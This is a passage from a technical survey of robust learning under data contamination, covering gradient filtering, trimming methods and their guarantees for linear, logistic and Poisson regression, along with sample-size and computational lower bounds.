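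To prove one half of the equivalence, suppose that more than 40% of the points lie farther than 10√V from ν in some direction. The weights can exclude at most 30% of the points, so at least a seventh of the total weight falls on the far ones. The variance in that direction is then at least 100V/7, or about 14V, which contradicts a variance of at most V. For the converse, suppose that no allowed weights give a small variance. By duality, there is then one mixture of directions in which more than a tenth of the points are far from ν. The proof samples at random from this mixture to find a single direction in which at least 1% of the points are far from ν.

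Hopkins and colleagues use a low-regret argument to show that the filter solves the reweighing task, as Zhu and colleagues did independently. In the best round of filtering, the variance is at most 60 times the promised value.

For heavy tails, the error is of order √(tr(Σ)/n) + σ√(log(1/δ)/n), which is the best possible. The logarithm multiplies only the variance in one direction, while in the geometric median-of-means it multiplies the sum over all directions. With 10,000 parameters and δ = 0.0001, this reduces the error from about 303σ/√n to 103σ/√n, before constants. The constants matter, however, because the proof uses 800 log(1/δ) blocks. At δ = 0.01 that is 3,685 blocks, more than the 1,700 gradients in the earlier example. Hopkins and colleagues did not try to reduce the constants.

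Pensia and colleagues apply the same idea to linear regression without estimating any gradients. They filter the inputs until their covariance is close to the identity, then fit the remaining examples with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of extreme outputs. Since the inputs do not change with the parameters, one filtering stage is enough, whereas gradients must be filtered again whenever the parameters change. When the clean inputs have identity covariance and bounded fourth moments, and the noise is independent of them, the method achieves the same error rate on heavy-tailed data as on Gaussian data. Poisoning a fraction ε of the examples adds an error of order σε^(3/4), or about 0.03σ when ε is 1%.

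## Linear regression with corrupted inputs and responses

The gradient in linear regression is the prediction error times the input, so an adversary who can change only the response y controls only the prediction error. An adversary who can also change the input x controls both factors, and can make a harmful example hard to detect by keeping its prediction error small. Corrupted inputs also make it hard to estimate how much the clean inputs vary in each direction, which most of the guarantees below depend on.

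### When only the responses are corrupted

Suppose 999 clean examples lie on the line y = x, with squared inputs that average 1, and one more example has input 1. If the adversary sets the response of this last example to −10,000, the least-squares slope drops to (999 − 10,000)/1,000 ≈ −9. The bad example is easy to find because its residual (response minus prediction) is about −9,991, while a clean example's residual is about ten times its input. Deleting the example with the largest absolute residual and refitting restores the slope to 1.

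An adversary who can corrupt only the responses can't easily hide a harmful example. The example's input is ordinary, so it can pull hard on the fit only if its residual is large. TORRENT relies on this when it drops the worst-fitting examples.

Trimming by residual can tolerate far more corruption if the adversary must decide which responses to change, and by how much, without seeing any data. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) studies this setting, with click fraud and fake ratings among its examples. For Gaussian inputs, the paper proves that the error falls to zero as n grows, even if all but n/log log n of the n responses are corrupt. With a million examples, about 62% of the responses could be corrupt, ignoring constants.

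This is possible because the changes cannot depend on the inputs, so their effects tend to cancel. Suppose the single input feature is standard Gaussian and the adversary adds 1,000 to half of the responses. Each change raises the fitted slope if the input is positive and lowers it if the input is negative. The least-squares slope is typically off by about 22 with 1,000 examples and by about 0.7 with a million. If the adversary adds a larger number instead, trimming removes those examples.

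An adversary who sees the inputs can set half of the responses to −x, so that two lines fit the data equally well. Even a small corrupted share ε causes an unavoidable error of order εσ, where σ² is now the variance of the noise in the responses.

When most responses are corrupt, a fixed trimming rule can get stuck. A bad fit gives some corrupted examples small residuals, so the rule keeps them and the next fit is equally bad. Suggala and colleagues show that rules like TORRENT's fail this way, and note that an earlier method with vanishing error could handle only about 1% corruption. Their method adds random noise to the trimming threshold in each round, which lets it escape bad fits. Each round is one least-squares fit, and the number of rounds grows only like log n. In their simulations, the method was up to 100 times faster than regression with the Huber loss.

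The method also applies to heavy-tailed noise if the rare large values are counted as blind corruption. It works even for Cauchy noise, which has no mean, whereas median-of-means methods need a finite variance.

### How a corrupted input hides its own error

Now let the adversary choose the input of the last example too, and suppose he submits x = 10,000 and y = −10,000. The least-squares slope becomes

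(999 − 10⁸)/(999 + 10⁸) ≈ −0.99998.

The line passes almost exactly through the bad example, whose residual is about 0.2. A clean example with input x now has a residual of about 2x. If the clean inputs are Gaussian, about 92% of them have larger residuals than the bad example, so trimming by residual would delete clean examples first.

A limit on the length of inputs would catch this outlier, but in high dimensions it fails too. Suppose there are 10,000 standard Gaussian features, so that a typical input has length 100, and the clean responses are y = u·x for some unit vector u. The adversary places 1% of the examples at x = 100u with y = −100. These inputs have ordinary lengths. Along u, the least-squares coefficient becomes

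(0.99 − 0.01 × 100 × 100)/(0.99 + 0.01 × 100²) ≈ −0.98,

although the true value is 1. The outliers have residuals of about −2, and the clean residuals have a standard deviation of about 2. Neither the length of the input nor the size of the residual gives the outliers away.

The outliers stand out in the gradients. Each outlier has a gradient of about 2 × 100 = 200 along u, so the outliers add almost 400 to the variance in that direction, where the clean gradients have a mean square of only about 12.

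### What the clean inputs must satisfy

Suppose a feature equals 10 in 1% of the examples and 0 in the rest. Its variance is about 1, but only the nonzero examples contain any information about its coefficient. An adversary who controls 1% of the data can rewrite the responses of all the nonzero examples and make any coefficient look right. A bound on the variance of the inputs is therefore not enough for robust regression.

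The usual remedy is a bound on the fourth moments. For a constant C and every direction u, the clean inputs must satisfy

E[(u·x)⁴] ≤ C · (E[(u·x)²])².

Theorists call this hypercontractivity. A Gaussian satisfies it with C = 3, while the feature in the example needs C = 100. Stretching or rotating the inputs does not change C, so the condition can hold even when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

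*Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) uses this condition to determine when a good fit to corrupted data is also a good fit to clean data. A linear function with a small loss on a 99% subset of the corrupted data may still have a large loss on the clean data, because that subset may leave out clean examples that the function fits badly. If the errors satisfy the same fourth-moment condition, however, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that any fraction ε of the clean examples accounts for at most √(Cε) of the total squared error. For Gaussian errors and ε = 1%, this bound is 17%, and the true maximum is about 8.5%. A function with a small loss on most of the corrupted data therefore has a small loss on the clean data too.

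Trying every subset of 99% of the examples takes exponential time, so Klivans and colleagues replace the search with a large convex program, using a technique called sum-of-squares. This works when the proof that any solution is good consists of sufficiently simple algebraic steps, which requires the fourth-moment bound to have such a proof too. Inputs that meet this requirement, such as Gaussian inputs, are called "certifiably" hypercontractive.

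Their guarantee bounds the squared loss by (1 + O(√ε)) times the smallest loss of any linear function, plus a term of order √ε that depends on the fourth moment of that best function's errors. It does not assume that the clean data follow a linear model or depend on the condition number κ of the inputs. However, according to later work on faster methods, the program is too large to be practical in high dimensions.

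### The gradient estimate sharpens near the solution

Methods based on gradients are much cheaper. As before, a clean example has the gradient

g = (x·(w − w*) − e) x,

with mean Σ(w − w*), where Σ is the input covariance and the noise e is independent of x with variance σ². The mean square of g along a unit vector v is

E[(x·(w − w*))² (v·x)²] + σ² E[(v·x)²].

The cross term vanishes because the noise is independent with mean zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fourth-moment condition bound the first term by C · E[(x·(w − w*))²] · E[(v·x)²]. The gradient variance is therefore at most a constant multiple of the squared distance to w*, plus a constant due to the noise.

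For standard Gaussian inputs and σ = 1, the variance of the gradient is largest in the direction of w − w*, where it equals 2‖w − w*‖² + 1. The table uses √ε times the standard deviation in this direction as the error of a robust estimate, with ε = 1%.

| Distance to w* | Standard deviation of clean gradients | Error of the estimate | Length of the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.2 | 1.42 | 10 |
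| 1 | 1.73 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

Progress stops at a distance of about σ√ε, where the error is as large as the gradient.

Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, also arrive at robust gradient steps, but by refining an initial estimate. When Σ is the identity, they start from the plug-in estimate, a single robust average of yx, whose error grows with the length of w*. They then repeatedly subtract the current predictions from the responses and run the estimator on the residuals, which amounts to taking further robust gradient steps of size 1. For Gaussian data, the final error is of order σε log(1/ε), which is optimal up to the logarithmic factor.

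Cherapanamjeri, Aras and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time*, show that one extra step achieves this accuracy. Ordinary robust descent first reduces the error to order σ√ε, and one more robust estimate on the other part of the data reduces it to order σε log(1/ε). The step requires light-tailed inputs with identity covariance, and light-tailed noise. Ignoring constants, the error falls only from 0.1σ to about 0.05σ at ε = 1%, but from 0.03σ to 0.007σ at ε = 0.1%.

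### How the condition number enters

Real inputs rarely have identity covariance. The covariance matrix of two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.9 already has a condition number of 19, because their sum has 19 times the variance of their difference.

Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026), in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, explain why this hurts robust descent. Scale the inputs so that the largest eigenvalue of Σ is 1 and the smallest is 1/κ. Far from w*, the robust estimate errs by about √ε‖w − w*‖. The true gradient is Σ(w − w*), and it can be as short as ‖w − w*‖/κ, when w is wrong in the direction in which the inputs vary least. The error relative to the gradient can therefore be as large as

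√ε · κ.

At ε = 1%, this is 0.5 for κ = 5 and 2 for κ = 20. At the larger κ, the bound no longer ensures that a step moves towards w*. The earlier analysis of robust descent required the rate α at which the estimation error grows to stay below the smallest curvature. Here α is about √ε and the smallest curvature is 1/κ, which gives the same condition. The guarantee therefore holds for contamination up to order 1/κ², which is 4% for κ = 5 but only 0.25% for κ = 20.

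This calculation combines two worst cases that never occur together. The clean gradients vary in proportion to the prediction error, which is the root-mean-square difference between the predictions of w and w*:

‖w − w*‖_Σ = √((w − w*)ᵀ Σ (w − w*)).

For a given distance ‖w − w*‖, the true gradient is shortest when w is wrong only in the direction of least variance. But the prediction error is then only ‖w − w*‖/√κ, so the gradients vary less and the estimate is better. In general, the true gradient is at least 1/√κ times as long as the prediction error, so the relative error of the estimate is at most of order √(εκ). At ε = 1%, √(εκ) is about 0.22 for κ = 5 and 0.45 for κ = 20.

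*Robust Regression Revisited* (Jambulapati, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that achieves this saving. Earlier analyses converted between Euclidean distance and prediction error twice, losing a factor of √κ each time. Jambulapati and colleagues avoid one of the conversions by measuring progress in prediction error throughout.

Their algorithm alternates between filtering the examples by their gradients and refitting the model, much as Sever does. They first prove that w is close to w* whenever the remaining gradients have a small variance and w nearly minimizes the loss on the remaining examples. Each step can undo the other, because refitting changes all the gradients and filtering changes the minimizer. But both steps lower the total loss of the remaining examples. If a refit barely lowers it, the average gradient was already small, and the algorithm can stop. This limits the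 number of refits to order 1/ε, up to logarithms, in any dimension, whereas the general analysis of Sever allows up to n.

Jambulapati and colleagues also accelerate robust gradient descent, so that the number of steps grows like √κ instead of κ, where κ is the condition number. Prasad and colleagues had left open whether this was possible. At κ = 100, acceleration cuts the number of steps about tenfold. But the accelerated method still requires εκ² to be small, where ε is the fraction of corrupted data, so at κ = 100 its guarantee covers contamination of at most about 0.01%.

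### Why the sample sizes differ so much

Because the adversary sees the data and w depends on them, the variance bound has to hold at every w at once. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart explain why this seems to take about d² examples, where d is the number of features. Suppose w − w* has length 1 and points along one clean input x₁, which has length √d. The prediction error on that example is √d, so the example's gradient has length d and adds d²/n to the variance over n examples. With 1,000 features, keeping this term at most 1 takes a million examples.

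Setting x₁ aside removes the problem. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart ignore the examples with large residuals in each round and put them back afterwards, because many may be clean. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with about d/ε examples, every w has a large subset of clean examples whose gradients have suitably bounded variance. Robust descent needs only one such subset at each w, so the subset may differ from one w to the next.

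The sharper bound based on prediction error is harder to establish. Jambulapati and colleagues check it on a grid of exponentially many parameter values, as in the proof for Sever, so the probability of failure at each point must be as small as e^(−d). Their tail inequality only guarantees about e^(−n/d), so n must again be of order d². Adil and colleagues keep the algorithm and improve the proof for Gaussian inputs by splitting each direction into a part along w − w* and a part independent of it. For fixed ε, the probability of failure then falls exponentially in n rather than n/d, so n need only grow in proportion to d, up to logarithmic factors. This answers a question that Jambulapati and colleagues raised, but only for Gaussian data.

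### The guarantees side by side

The table compares prediction errors and sample sizes for Gaussian inputs and noise, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Most figures, including those for Bakshi and Prasad's 2021 sum-of-squares method, follow the comparison by Adil and colleagues. The figures for Sever come from Jambulapati and colleagues. The last column lists what each method assumes about the clean inputs and, where κ matters, how small ε has to be.

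| Method | Examples needed | For d = 1,000 and ε = 1% | Running time | Prediction error | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sever | d⁵/ε² | 10¹⁹ | polynomial | σκ√ε | bounded fourth moments, εκ² small |
| Klivans and colleagues | d²/ε² | 10¹⁰ | polynomial | σ√ε | certifiable moments |
| Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, Σ = identity | d/ε² | 10⁷ | polynomial | σε log(1/ε) | Gaussian |
| Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, Σ unknown | d²/ε² | 10¹⁰ | polynomial | σε log(1/ε) | Gaussian |
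| Bakshi and Prasad | d²/ε² | 10¹⁰ | polynomial | σε^(3/4) | certifiable moments |
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | d/ε | 10⁵ | ndκ/ε⁶ | σκ√ε | bounded fourth moments, εκ² small |
| Jambulapati and colleagues, accelerated | d/ε | 10⁵ | nd√κ | σκ√ε | bounded fourth moments, εκ² small |
| Jambulapati and colleagues, alternating | d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ | 10¹² | nd√κ/ε | σ√(εκ) | bounded fourth moments, εκ small |
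| Adil and colleagues | d/ε⁴ | 10¹¹ | nd√κ/ε | σ√(εκ) | Gaussian, εκ small |

The proofs need these sample sizes, but the methods may work with far fewer examples in practice. Sever did well with 5,000 examples and 500 features in its ridge regression test. At ε = 1%, the factor 1/ε⁴ in the latest result's sample size is 100 million. That sample size, d/ε⁴, is smaller than d²/ε² only when d exceeds 1/ε², which is 10,000 features. Below that, the method of Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart for an unknown Σ needs fewer examples and has a smaller error, and the newer method's advantage is speed.

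That method first estimates the unknown Σ robustly, because outliers distort the ordinary covariance of the data. This step requires the d² examples. The method then uses the estimate to rescale the inputs so that they vary about equally in all directions. The condition number of the rescaled problem is close to 1, so neither the error nor the assumptions depend on κ.

### Evidence that skipping the covariance has a price

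All the methods in the table that use about d examples either require Σ to be known or have guarantees that worsen as κ grows. Two lower bounds by Adil and colleagues suggest that this is unavoidable for fast algorithms. Both bounds are computational, since about d/ε² examples suffice for an error of order σε if computing time is unlimited.

The first bound concerns statistical query algorithms. Instead of seeing individual examples, such an algorithm chooses a function of one example and receives the function's average over the distribution, up to a small error. Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so a more precise query corresponds to a larger sample. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart noted in 2018 that all recent algorithms for robust estimation in high dimensions fit this model. They proved that with a bounded but unknown covariance, no such algorithm can guarantee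 an error well below √ε unless it makes exponentially many queries or uses a query so precise that answering it from samples would take about d² examples.

Adil and colleagues extend this to any κ with εκ below a constant, and the limit on the error becomes √(εκ). In their hard case, the clean inputs have variance 1/κ along a hidden direction v and variance 1 in all others, and w* points along v. The adversary adds outliers so that, for every value of y, the first three moments of the inputs along v match those of a standard Gaussian. Averages of linear, quadratic and cubic functions of the inputs are then the same as if x and y were unrelated, so the algorithm has to use higher moments to find v. In high dimensions there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular candidates for v, and a query aimed at the wrong one returns almost the same answer as pure noise. An algorithm that cannot find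 v can do little better than answer w = 0, whose error is of order √(εκ).

The number of examples in this bound is about d²/(√κ · e^(c/ε)) for some constant c. If c were 1, e^(c/ε) would be about 22,000 at ε = 10% and about 10⁴³ at ε = 1%. The bound is therefore informative only when ε is at least of order 1/log d, and it is of little use for lightly contaminated datasets of ordinary size.

The second bound covers the case where εκ is above a constant, for which no fast method in the table has any guarantee. It uses a different class of algorithms, which test the data with polynomials of low degree. This class includes many methods based on eigenvectors. Suppose that ε = 1% and κ = 100. Along v, the clean inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the coefficient is 10, so the predictions have a standard deviation of 1. The adversary draws the outliers from a Gaussian that has a standard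 deviation of about 10 along v and a negative correlation with y. In the combined data,

- the variance along v is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 99 ≈ 1, as in every other direction, and
- the covariance between the input along v and y is 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 9.9 = 0.

With unlimited data, least squares would return w = 0. A Gaussian with the required variances and covariance exists only if εκ is at least 1 − ε, so the adversary becomes able to cancel the signal roughly where the guarantees' condition εκ < 1 fails.

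A histogram along v would expose the outliers at once, because they spread 100 times as widely as the clean points. The learner does not know v, though, and Adil and colleagues prove that low-degree tests cannot tell these data from pure noise unless the number of examples is at least of order

min(dε²κ², ε²d²),

up to logarithms. With a million features, ε = 1% and κ = 500, this is 25 million examples, or 25 times the number of features. They also show that an efficient regression method whose error is at most a tenth of the size of the signal would solve the testing problem. If the low-degree bound reflects what all efficient algorithms can do, which is a conjecture, then such methods can't improve on the answer w = 0 by more than a constant factor with fewer examples.

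A learner with many more than ε²d² examples can avoid this problem, because efficient algorithms can then estimate the covariance Σ. A reliable estimate would show that the clean inputs barely vary along v, which the outliers conceal. When the condition number κ is below √d, the bound dε²κ² is lower than ε²d². Adil and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that works with so few examples, and whether one exists is an open question.

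### Sparse regression

If only k of the d coefficients are nonzero, a learner can often succeed with far fewer than d examples. Suggala and colleagues adapt their trimming method to this case for blind corruption of the responses, and it needs about k log² d examples. With 10,000 features, ten of which have nonzero coefficients, that is about 850 examples before constants, compared with 850,000 for the ordinary version.

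Corrupted inputs also make the sparse problem harder. In 2017, Balakrishnan and colleagues gave a method that tolerates them under Huber contamination with Gaussian inputs. According to Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, the method's error grows with the length of w*, and the method does not scale to many features because it solves a convex program inside each step of another.

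## Logistic regression and other generalized linear models

In linear regression, an adversary can make an example's gradient arbitrarily large by changing its response, because a response can be any number. One false class label has a limited effect because labels have only a few possible values, but corrupted inputs are as dangerous as in linear regression.

### One family of models

A generalized linear model predicts an output y from the single number θ = w·x. Given the input, y has the probability (or density)

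c(y) · exp(yθ − b(θ)),

where the function b determines the kind of output. The mean of y is b′(θ), and its variance is b″(θ). Choosing b(θ) = θ²/2 gives linear regression with noise of variance 1. Choosing b(θ) = e^θ gives Poisson regression, which models counts, such as the number of calls to a helpline in an hour. Choosing b(θ) = log(1 + e^θ) gives logistic regression, where y is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and 0 otherwise.

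The usual loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Without the terms that do not depend on w, it is b(w·x) − y(w·x), and its gradient is

(b′(w·x) − y) x.

As in linear regression, the gradient is the prediction error times the input. In Poisson regression the error has no upper limit, since an adversary can report an arbitrarily large count. In logistic regression the error is the difference between a probability and 0 or 1, so it is at most 1.

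With labels of +1 and −1, the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), and its gradient is

−y x / (1 + exp(y w·x)).

The factor 1/(1 + exp(y w·x)) is the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label, so the gradient is never longer than x. The same holds for the hinge loss, whose gradient is either −yx or zero. For both losses, the variance of the gradients in any direction is at most the mean square of the inputs in that direction, whatever w is. With squared loss, the variance grows as w moves away from the best parameters.

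### What a flipped label can do

If the model gives the label +1 a probability p, a positive example has the gradient −(1 − p)x and a negative one has px, so flipping a label adds x to the gradient or subtracts it. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and an adversary flips 1% of the labels to push the average gradient along a direction u, perpendicular to w*. The adversary does best by flipping the examples with the largest components along u. These components average about 2.7, so the average gradient shifts by about 0.027, regardless of the number of features. With 10,000 features, an adversary who can also choose the inputs could shift the average gradient by up to 1, using inputs of ordinary length.

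Flipped labels are hardest to detect near the decision boundary, where w·x = 0. Flipping the label of a positive example raises its loss by exactly w·x. If w·x is 5, the loss rises from 0.007 to 5.007, but if w·x is 0.1, it rises by only 0.1.

An adversary can exploit this by coordinating flips near the boundary. Suppose w* has length 1 and the adversary flips only labels of inputs within 0.1 of the boundary, which are about 8% of all inputs. Each flip then changes an example's loss by at most 0.1. By choosing the inputs with the largest components along u, the adversary can still shift the average gradient by about 0.016, or 60% of the unrestricted maximum. The curvature of the loss along u is about 0.2, so the fitted parameters move by about 0.08. This tilts the boundary by less than 5 degrees and changes the prediction for about 2.5% of inputs.

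### Why the parameters need a limit

The curvature of the logistic loss along a unit vector v is the average of p(1 − p)(v·x)², where p is the predicted probability. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 on the decision boundary, but only 0.007 where w·x is 5 and 0.00005 where it is 10. As w grows, the model becomes confident about more examples, and these contribute almost no curvature. For standard Gaussian inputs, the smallest curvature in any direction is about 0.14 when w has length 1 and about 0.0012 when it has length 10. If some hyperplane separates the two labels perfectly, scaling up the w that defines it drives the loss towards zero, so no w minimizes the loss.

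Prasad and colleagues therefore confine w to a bounded set, on which the curvature is at least some τ > 0. They assume Huber contamination with ε below a constant, labels that follow the logistic model, and inputs with bounded eighth moments. Their robust gradient descent then converges geometrically to within a distance of order

√(‖Σ‖ ε log d) / τ

of w*, where ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance of the inputs in any direction. (The printed corollary has 1 minus the contraction factor in place of τ, because it inherits the missing step size from their general theorem.) For the sampling error to be this small, each step needs about d²/ε examples when d is large, ignoring logarithms. With 1,000 features and 1% contamination, that is 100 million.

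Their theorem for other generalized linear models adds a condition on how much the predicted mean b′(w·x) changes with w. For k = 1, 2 and 4, it requires

E|b′(w·x) − b′(w*·x)|²ᵏ ≤ L‖w − w*‖²ᵏ + B.

The constant L determines how fast the error of the gradient estimate grows with the distance from w*, and B determines the error that remains at w*. Linear regression has B = 0. Logistic regression has L = 0, because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. The error bound is then the same everywhere, so the limit on ε does not tighten as the condition number of the inputs grows.

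The bound is still weak for large parameters because the curvature τ is small. At ε = 1% and with standard Gaussian inputs, √ε/τ is about 0.7 if the allowed set is a ball of radius 1. For a ball of radius 10 it is about 80, which exceeds the ball's diameter of 20. Prasad and colleagues point out that the error of an earlier plug-in method for Gaussian inputs grows with the length of w*, and that their method avoids this. In logistic regression, however, their bound still depends on the length of w* through τ.

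### Bounding the loss instead of the parameters

A flat loss makes w* hard to locate, but it also means that a wrong w costs little. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this in their theorems on classification, which bound the excess loss and make no assumption about how the labels arise. For the hinge loss, they assume that

- the clean inputs have a mean square of at most 1 in every direction, and
- at most a share of order ε^(1/4) of them lies within a distance ε^(1/4) of any hyperplane.

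Given about (d/ε) log(d/ε) examples under strong contamination, Sever then returns, with probability at least 9/10, parameters whose expected hinge loss exceeds that of any other parameters by at most order ε^(1/4). For the logistic loss, the rate and the distance in the second assumption both gain a factor √log(1/ε). (The main text prints the logistic loss with the wrong sign, but the appendix has it right.)

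The proof first confines w to a ball of radius r. The first assumption then bounds the variance of the clean gradients at every w in the ball, because no gradient is longer than its input. Sever's general theorem also requires the average clean gradient to be close to the population gradient at every w. Diakonikolas and colleagues could not see how to establish this for generalized linear models with a reasonable number of examples, so they require it only at the best parameters in the ball. Elsewhere, they require only that the average clean loss be within order (1 + r)√ε of the population risk. Sever finds a w whose average clean loss is, by convexity, within order r√ε of the lowest in the ball. Because the two losses are close, this w also nearly minimizes the population risk over the ball.

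The second assumption limits how much the loss rises when w is confined to the ball. If the best parameters are longer than r, they can be shrunk to length r without changing their direction. Where |w·x| is still above 1 after shrinking, the hinge loss does not rise, since correctly classified examples have zero loss and the loss of misclassified ones falls. The loss can rise only where |w·x| is at most 1, within a distance 1/r of the boundary, and there it is at most 2. By the second assumption, only a share of order 1/r of the inputs lies in this strip. The total excess is therefore of order r√ε + 1/r, which is smallest at r = ε^(−1/4). The logistic loss never reaches zero, so shrinking w also raises it slightly outside the strip. The proof therefore widens the strip, which produces the extra logarithm.

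At ε = 1%, the radius is about 3.2 and the rate is 0.32, ignoring constants. Always answering w = 0 gives a hinge loss of 1, so the guarantee is modest. Reducing the rate to 0.1 requires ε = 0.01%.

Many datasets violate the second assumption. For example, if a feature counts a word that is absent from 95% of emails, 95% of the inputs lie on the hyperplane where that feature is zero. The assumption is unnecessary if the best parameters are known to have length at most r, and the excess loss is then of order (1 + r)√ε.

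### Trimming by likelihood

The bounds so far allow for corrupted inputs. If an adversary can change only labels, a simpler method has a better rate. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Das and colleagues, 2022) analyzes an old heuristic that fits the model to the examples to which it assigns the highest likelihood.

1. Discard the εn examples whose labels have the largest absolute values.
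2. Start from w = 0.
3. Among the remaining examples, select the (1 − 2ε)n with the smallest loss at the current w.
4. Refit the model on the selected examples, keeping w within a ball of radius R.
5. If the refit lowers the average loss of the selected examples by less than a small amount η, stop and return the parameters from before the refit. Otherwise go back to step 3.

Every round except the last lowers the loss by at least η, so the method stops after order 1/η rounds if the loss is bounded. The problem is convex in w for a fixed selection but not in w and the selection together, so the method may miss the global optimum. Awasthi and colleagues prove that it stops at a point where the selected examples' loss has almost no slope towards w*, and that every such point is close to w*.

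The results in the table assume that the inputs are sub-Gaussian and that the adversary inspects the data before replacing εn labels. For logistic and Poisson regression, they also require the length of w* to be at most a constant. The number of examples is of order d/ε². The table gives the distance to w* up to constants, with the old rate √ε for comparison.

| Model | Distance to w* | At ε = 1% | At ε = 0.01% |
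|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise variance σ² | σε log(1/ε) | 0.046σ | 0.0009σ |
| Logistic | ε log(1/ε) | 0.046 | 0.0009 |
| Poisson | ε exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 | 0.0021 |
| √ε | | 0.1 | 0.01 |

All three rates are below ε^(1−c) for any fixed c > 0 once ε is small enough, and no method can do better than order ε. For a binomial model, where y counts the successes in m trials, the rate is ε√(log(m/ε) log(1/ε)/m), so more trials per example make the estimate more accurate. The linear-regression rate also holds for other models in which b″ lies between two positive constants.

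A rough calculation for linear regression explains the rate. In the worst case, all the corrupted labels survive the selection near w*, and the method discards an equal number of clean examples. These have the largest residuals among the clean examples, starting at about 2.6σ when ε is 1%, so no surviving corrupted label can have a residual larger than that. The adversary also picks examples whose inputs have large components in a chosen direction, about 2.7 on average. Together, the corrupted labels shift the average gradient by at most about 0.01 × 2.6 × 2.7σ ≈ 0.07σ, and discarding the clean examples adds a similar amount. Both 2.6 and 2.7 grow like √log(1/ε) as ε shrinks, so their product gives the logarithm in the rate.

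In logistic regression, flipped labels near the decision boundary go undetected because their losses are ordinary. The method tolerates them because each one shifts the gradient by no more than the size of its input. Poisson regression has a worse rate because the spread of the counts grows with their mean. If w·x is standard Gaussian, the largest 1% of the mean counts are above 10, where false counts are harder to detect.

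Earlier analyses of such trimming methods in linear regression proved error bounds of order σ, which do not shrink with ε, or of order σ√ε. Awasthi and colleagues also note that the fast method of Jambulapati and colleagues for generalized linear models does not cover Poisson or binomial regression, because it requires b″ to lie between two positive constants.

As in linear regression, trimming alone fails when the adversary can choose inputs, so Awasthi and colleagues first filter the inputs, as Pensia, Jog and Loh had done for regression, and then trim by likelihood. This achieves the same rates when both inputs and labels are corrupted, but the learner must know the covariance of the clean inputs. When only labels are corrupted, the learner can compute the covariance from the inputs and use it to rescale them, so the method works for any covariance.

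### When the test data also shift

A model may have to work on data that differ from even the clean training distribution. Distributionally robust optimization prepares for this by minimizing the loss on the worst distribution within a given distance of a reference distribution P. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, study this problem when the training sample from P is also under strong contamination. They solve

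min over w of max over Q of E[ℓ(w; z)], with z drawn from Q and W₁(P, Q) ≤ ρ.

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance by which one must move the probability mass of P to turn it into Q. The loss must be a convex function of w·x for each label, with a slope of at most ζ, and must satisfy a technical condition that makes it easy to optimize. The covariance of the clean data must be at most σ² in every direction. With about d/ε examples, up to logarithms, the method finds parameters whose worst-case loss is within order

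‖w*‖ σζ√ε

of the best, where w* now minimizes the worst-case loss.

The limit on the slope excludes squared loss because a small average shift in the inputs can raise it without limit. If a share q of the inputs moves by a distance ρ/q, the average shift is only ρ, but the average squared loss can rise by order ρ²/q, which grows as q shrinks. The same move raises the average logistic loss by at most ρ‖w‖. If only inputs can shift, the worst-case logistic loss is exactly the ordinary loss plus ρ‖w‖, so the problem becomes regularized logistic regression.

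The learner then has to minimize this sum from corrupted data. The method replaces the slope of each example's loss with a multiplier βᵢ of size at most 3ζ. The update direction for w is the average of βᵢxᵢ, which the method estimates with a robust mean estimator. Because the multipliers are bounded, a single condition on the clean inputs is enough for every step. The method updates the multipliers from the raw data, including outliers, and the proof shows that this is harmless.

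Some earlier approaches treat outliers as another kind of shift and enlarge the set of distributions Q to include them. Li and colleagues object that the guarantees can then depend on the dimension, or fail to match ordinary robust learning when ρ is 0. Other versions measure distance by how much Q reweights the data. These give extra weight to extreme examples, which can increase the outliers' influence.

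At ρ = 0, the result of Li and colleagues gives a guarantee for ordinary logistic regression without the assumption about hyperplanes. But the error bound grows with ‖w*‖. Ignoring constants, at ε = 1% and σ = 1 the bound exceeds 0.69, the logistic loss of w = 0, once ‖w*‖ is above about 7.

### Classification at the lowest possible error

A small loss is usually a means to classifying correctly, and Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) bound the misclassification rate directly in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*. They assume that an unknown classifier from a given class labels every clean example without error. An adversary inspects the sample and replaces up to a share ε of the examples, both inputs and labels. The learner also receives clean, unlabeled inputs from the same distribution. The goal is a misclassification rate on clean data of at most ε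 + s, where the learner chooses the small margin s.

A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input cannot in general guarantee an error below 2ε. Suppose one email makes up 2% of the data and the adversary flips the labels on half of its copies, so ε = 1%. The data then look the same whether or not the email is spam. A fixed answer is wrong on 2% of the data in one of the two cases, while a coin toss is wrong on 1% on average in both.

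The method generalizes the coin toss. In each round, it takes the majority vote of a weighted mixture of candidate classifiers. It scores each candidate by how often the vote disagrees with it, minus an estimate of how much corruption the data must contain if that candidate is correct, and then moves weight towards high-scoring candidates. A lemma by Blanc shows that the mixture's average score is small in every round. Because the weight updates are low-regret, each candidate's average score over many rounds is also small, as in the analysis of the spectral filter by Zhu and colleagues. This includes the true classifier, which the learner never has to identify. The estimated corruption for the true classifier is at most about ε, so the votes disagree with it on at most about ε of the inputs on average. The final classifier uses the vote from a randomly chosen round.

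Klivans and colleagues prove three versions of the result, each with failure probability δ.

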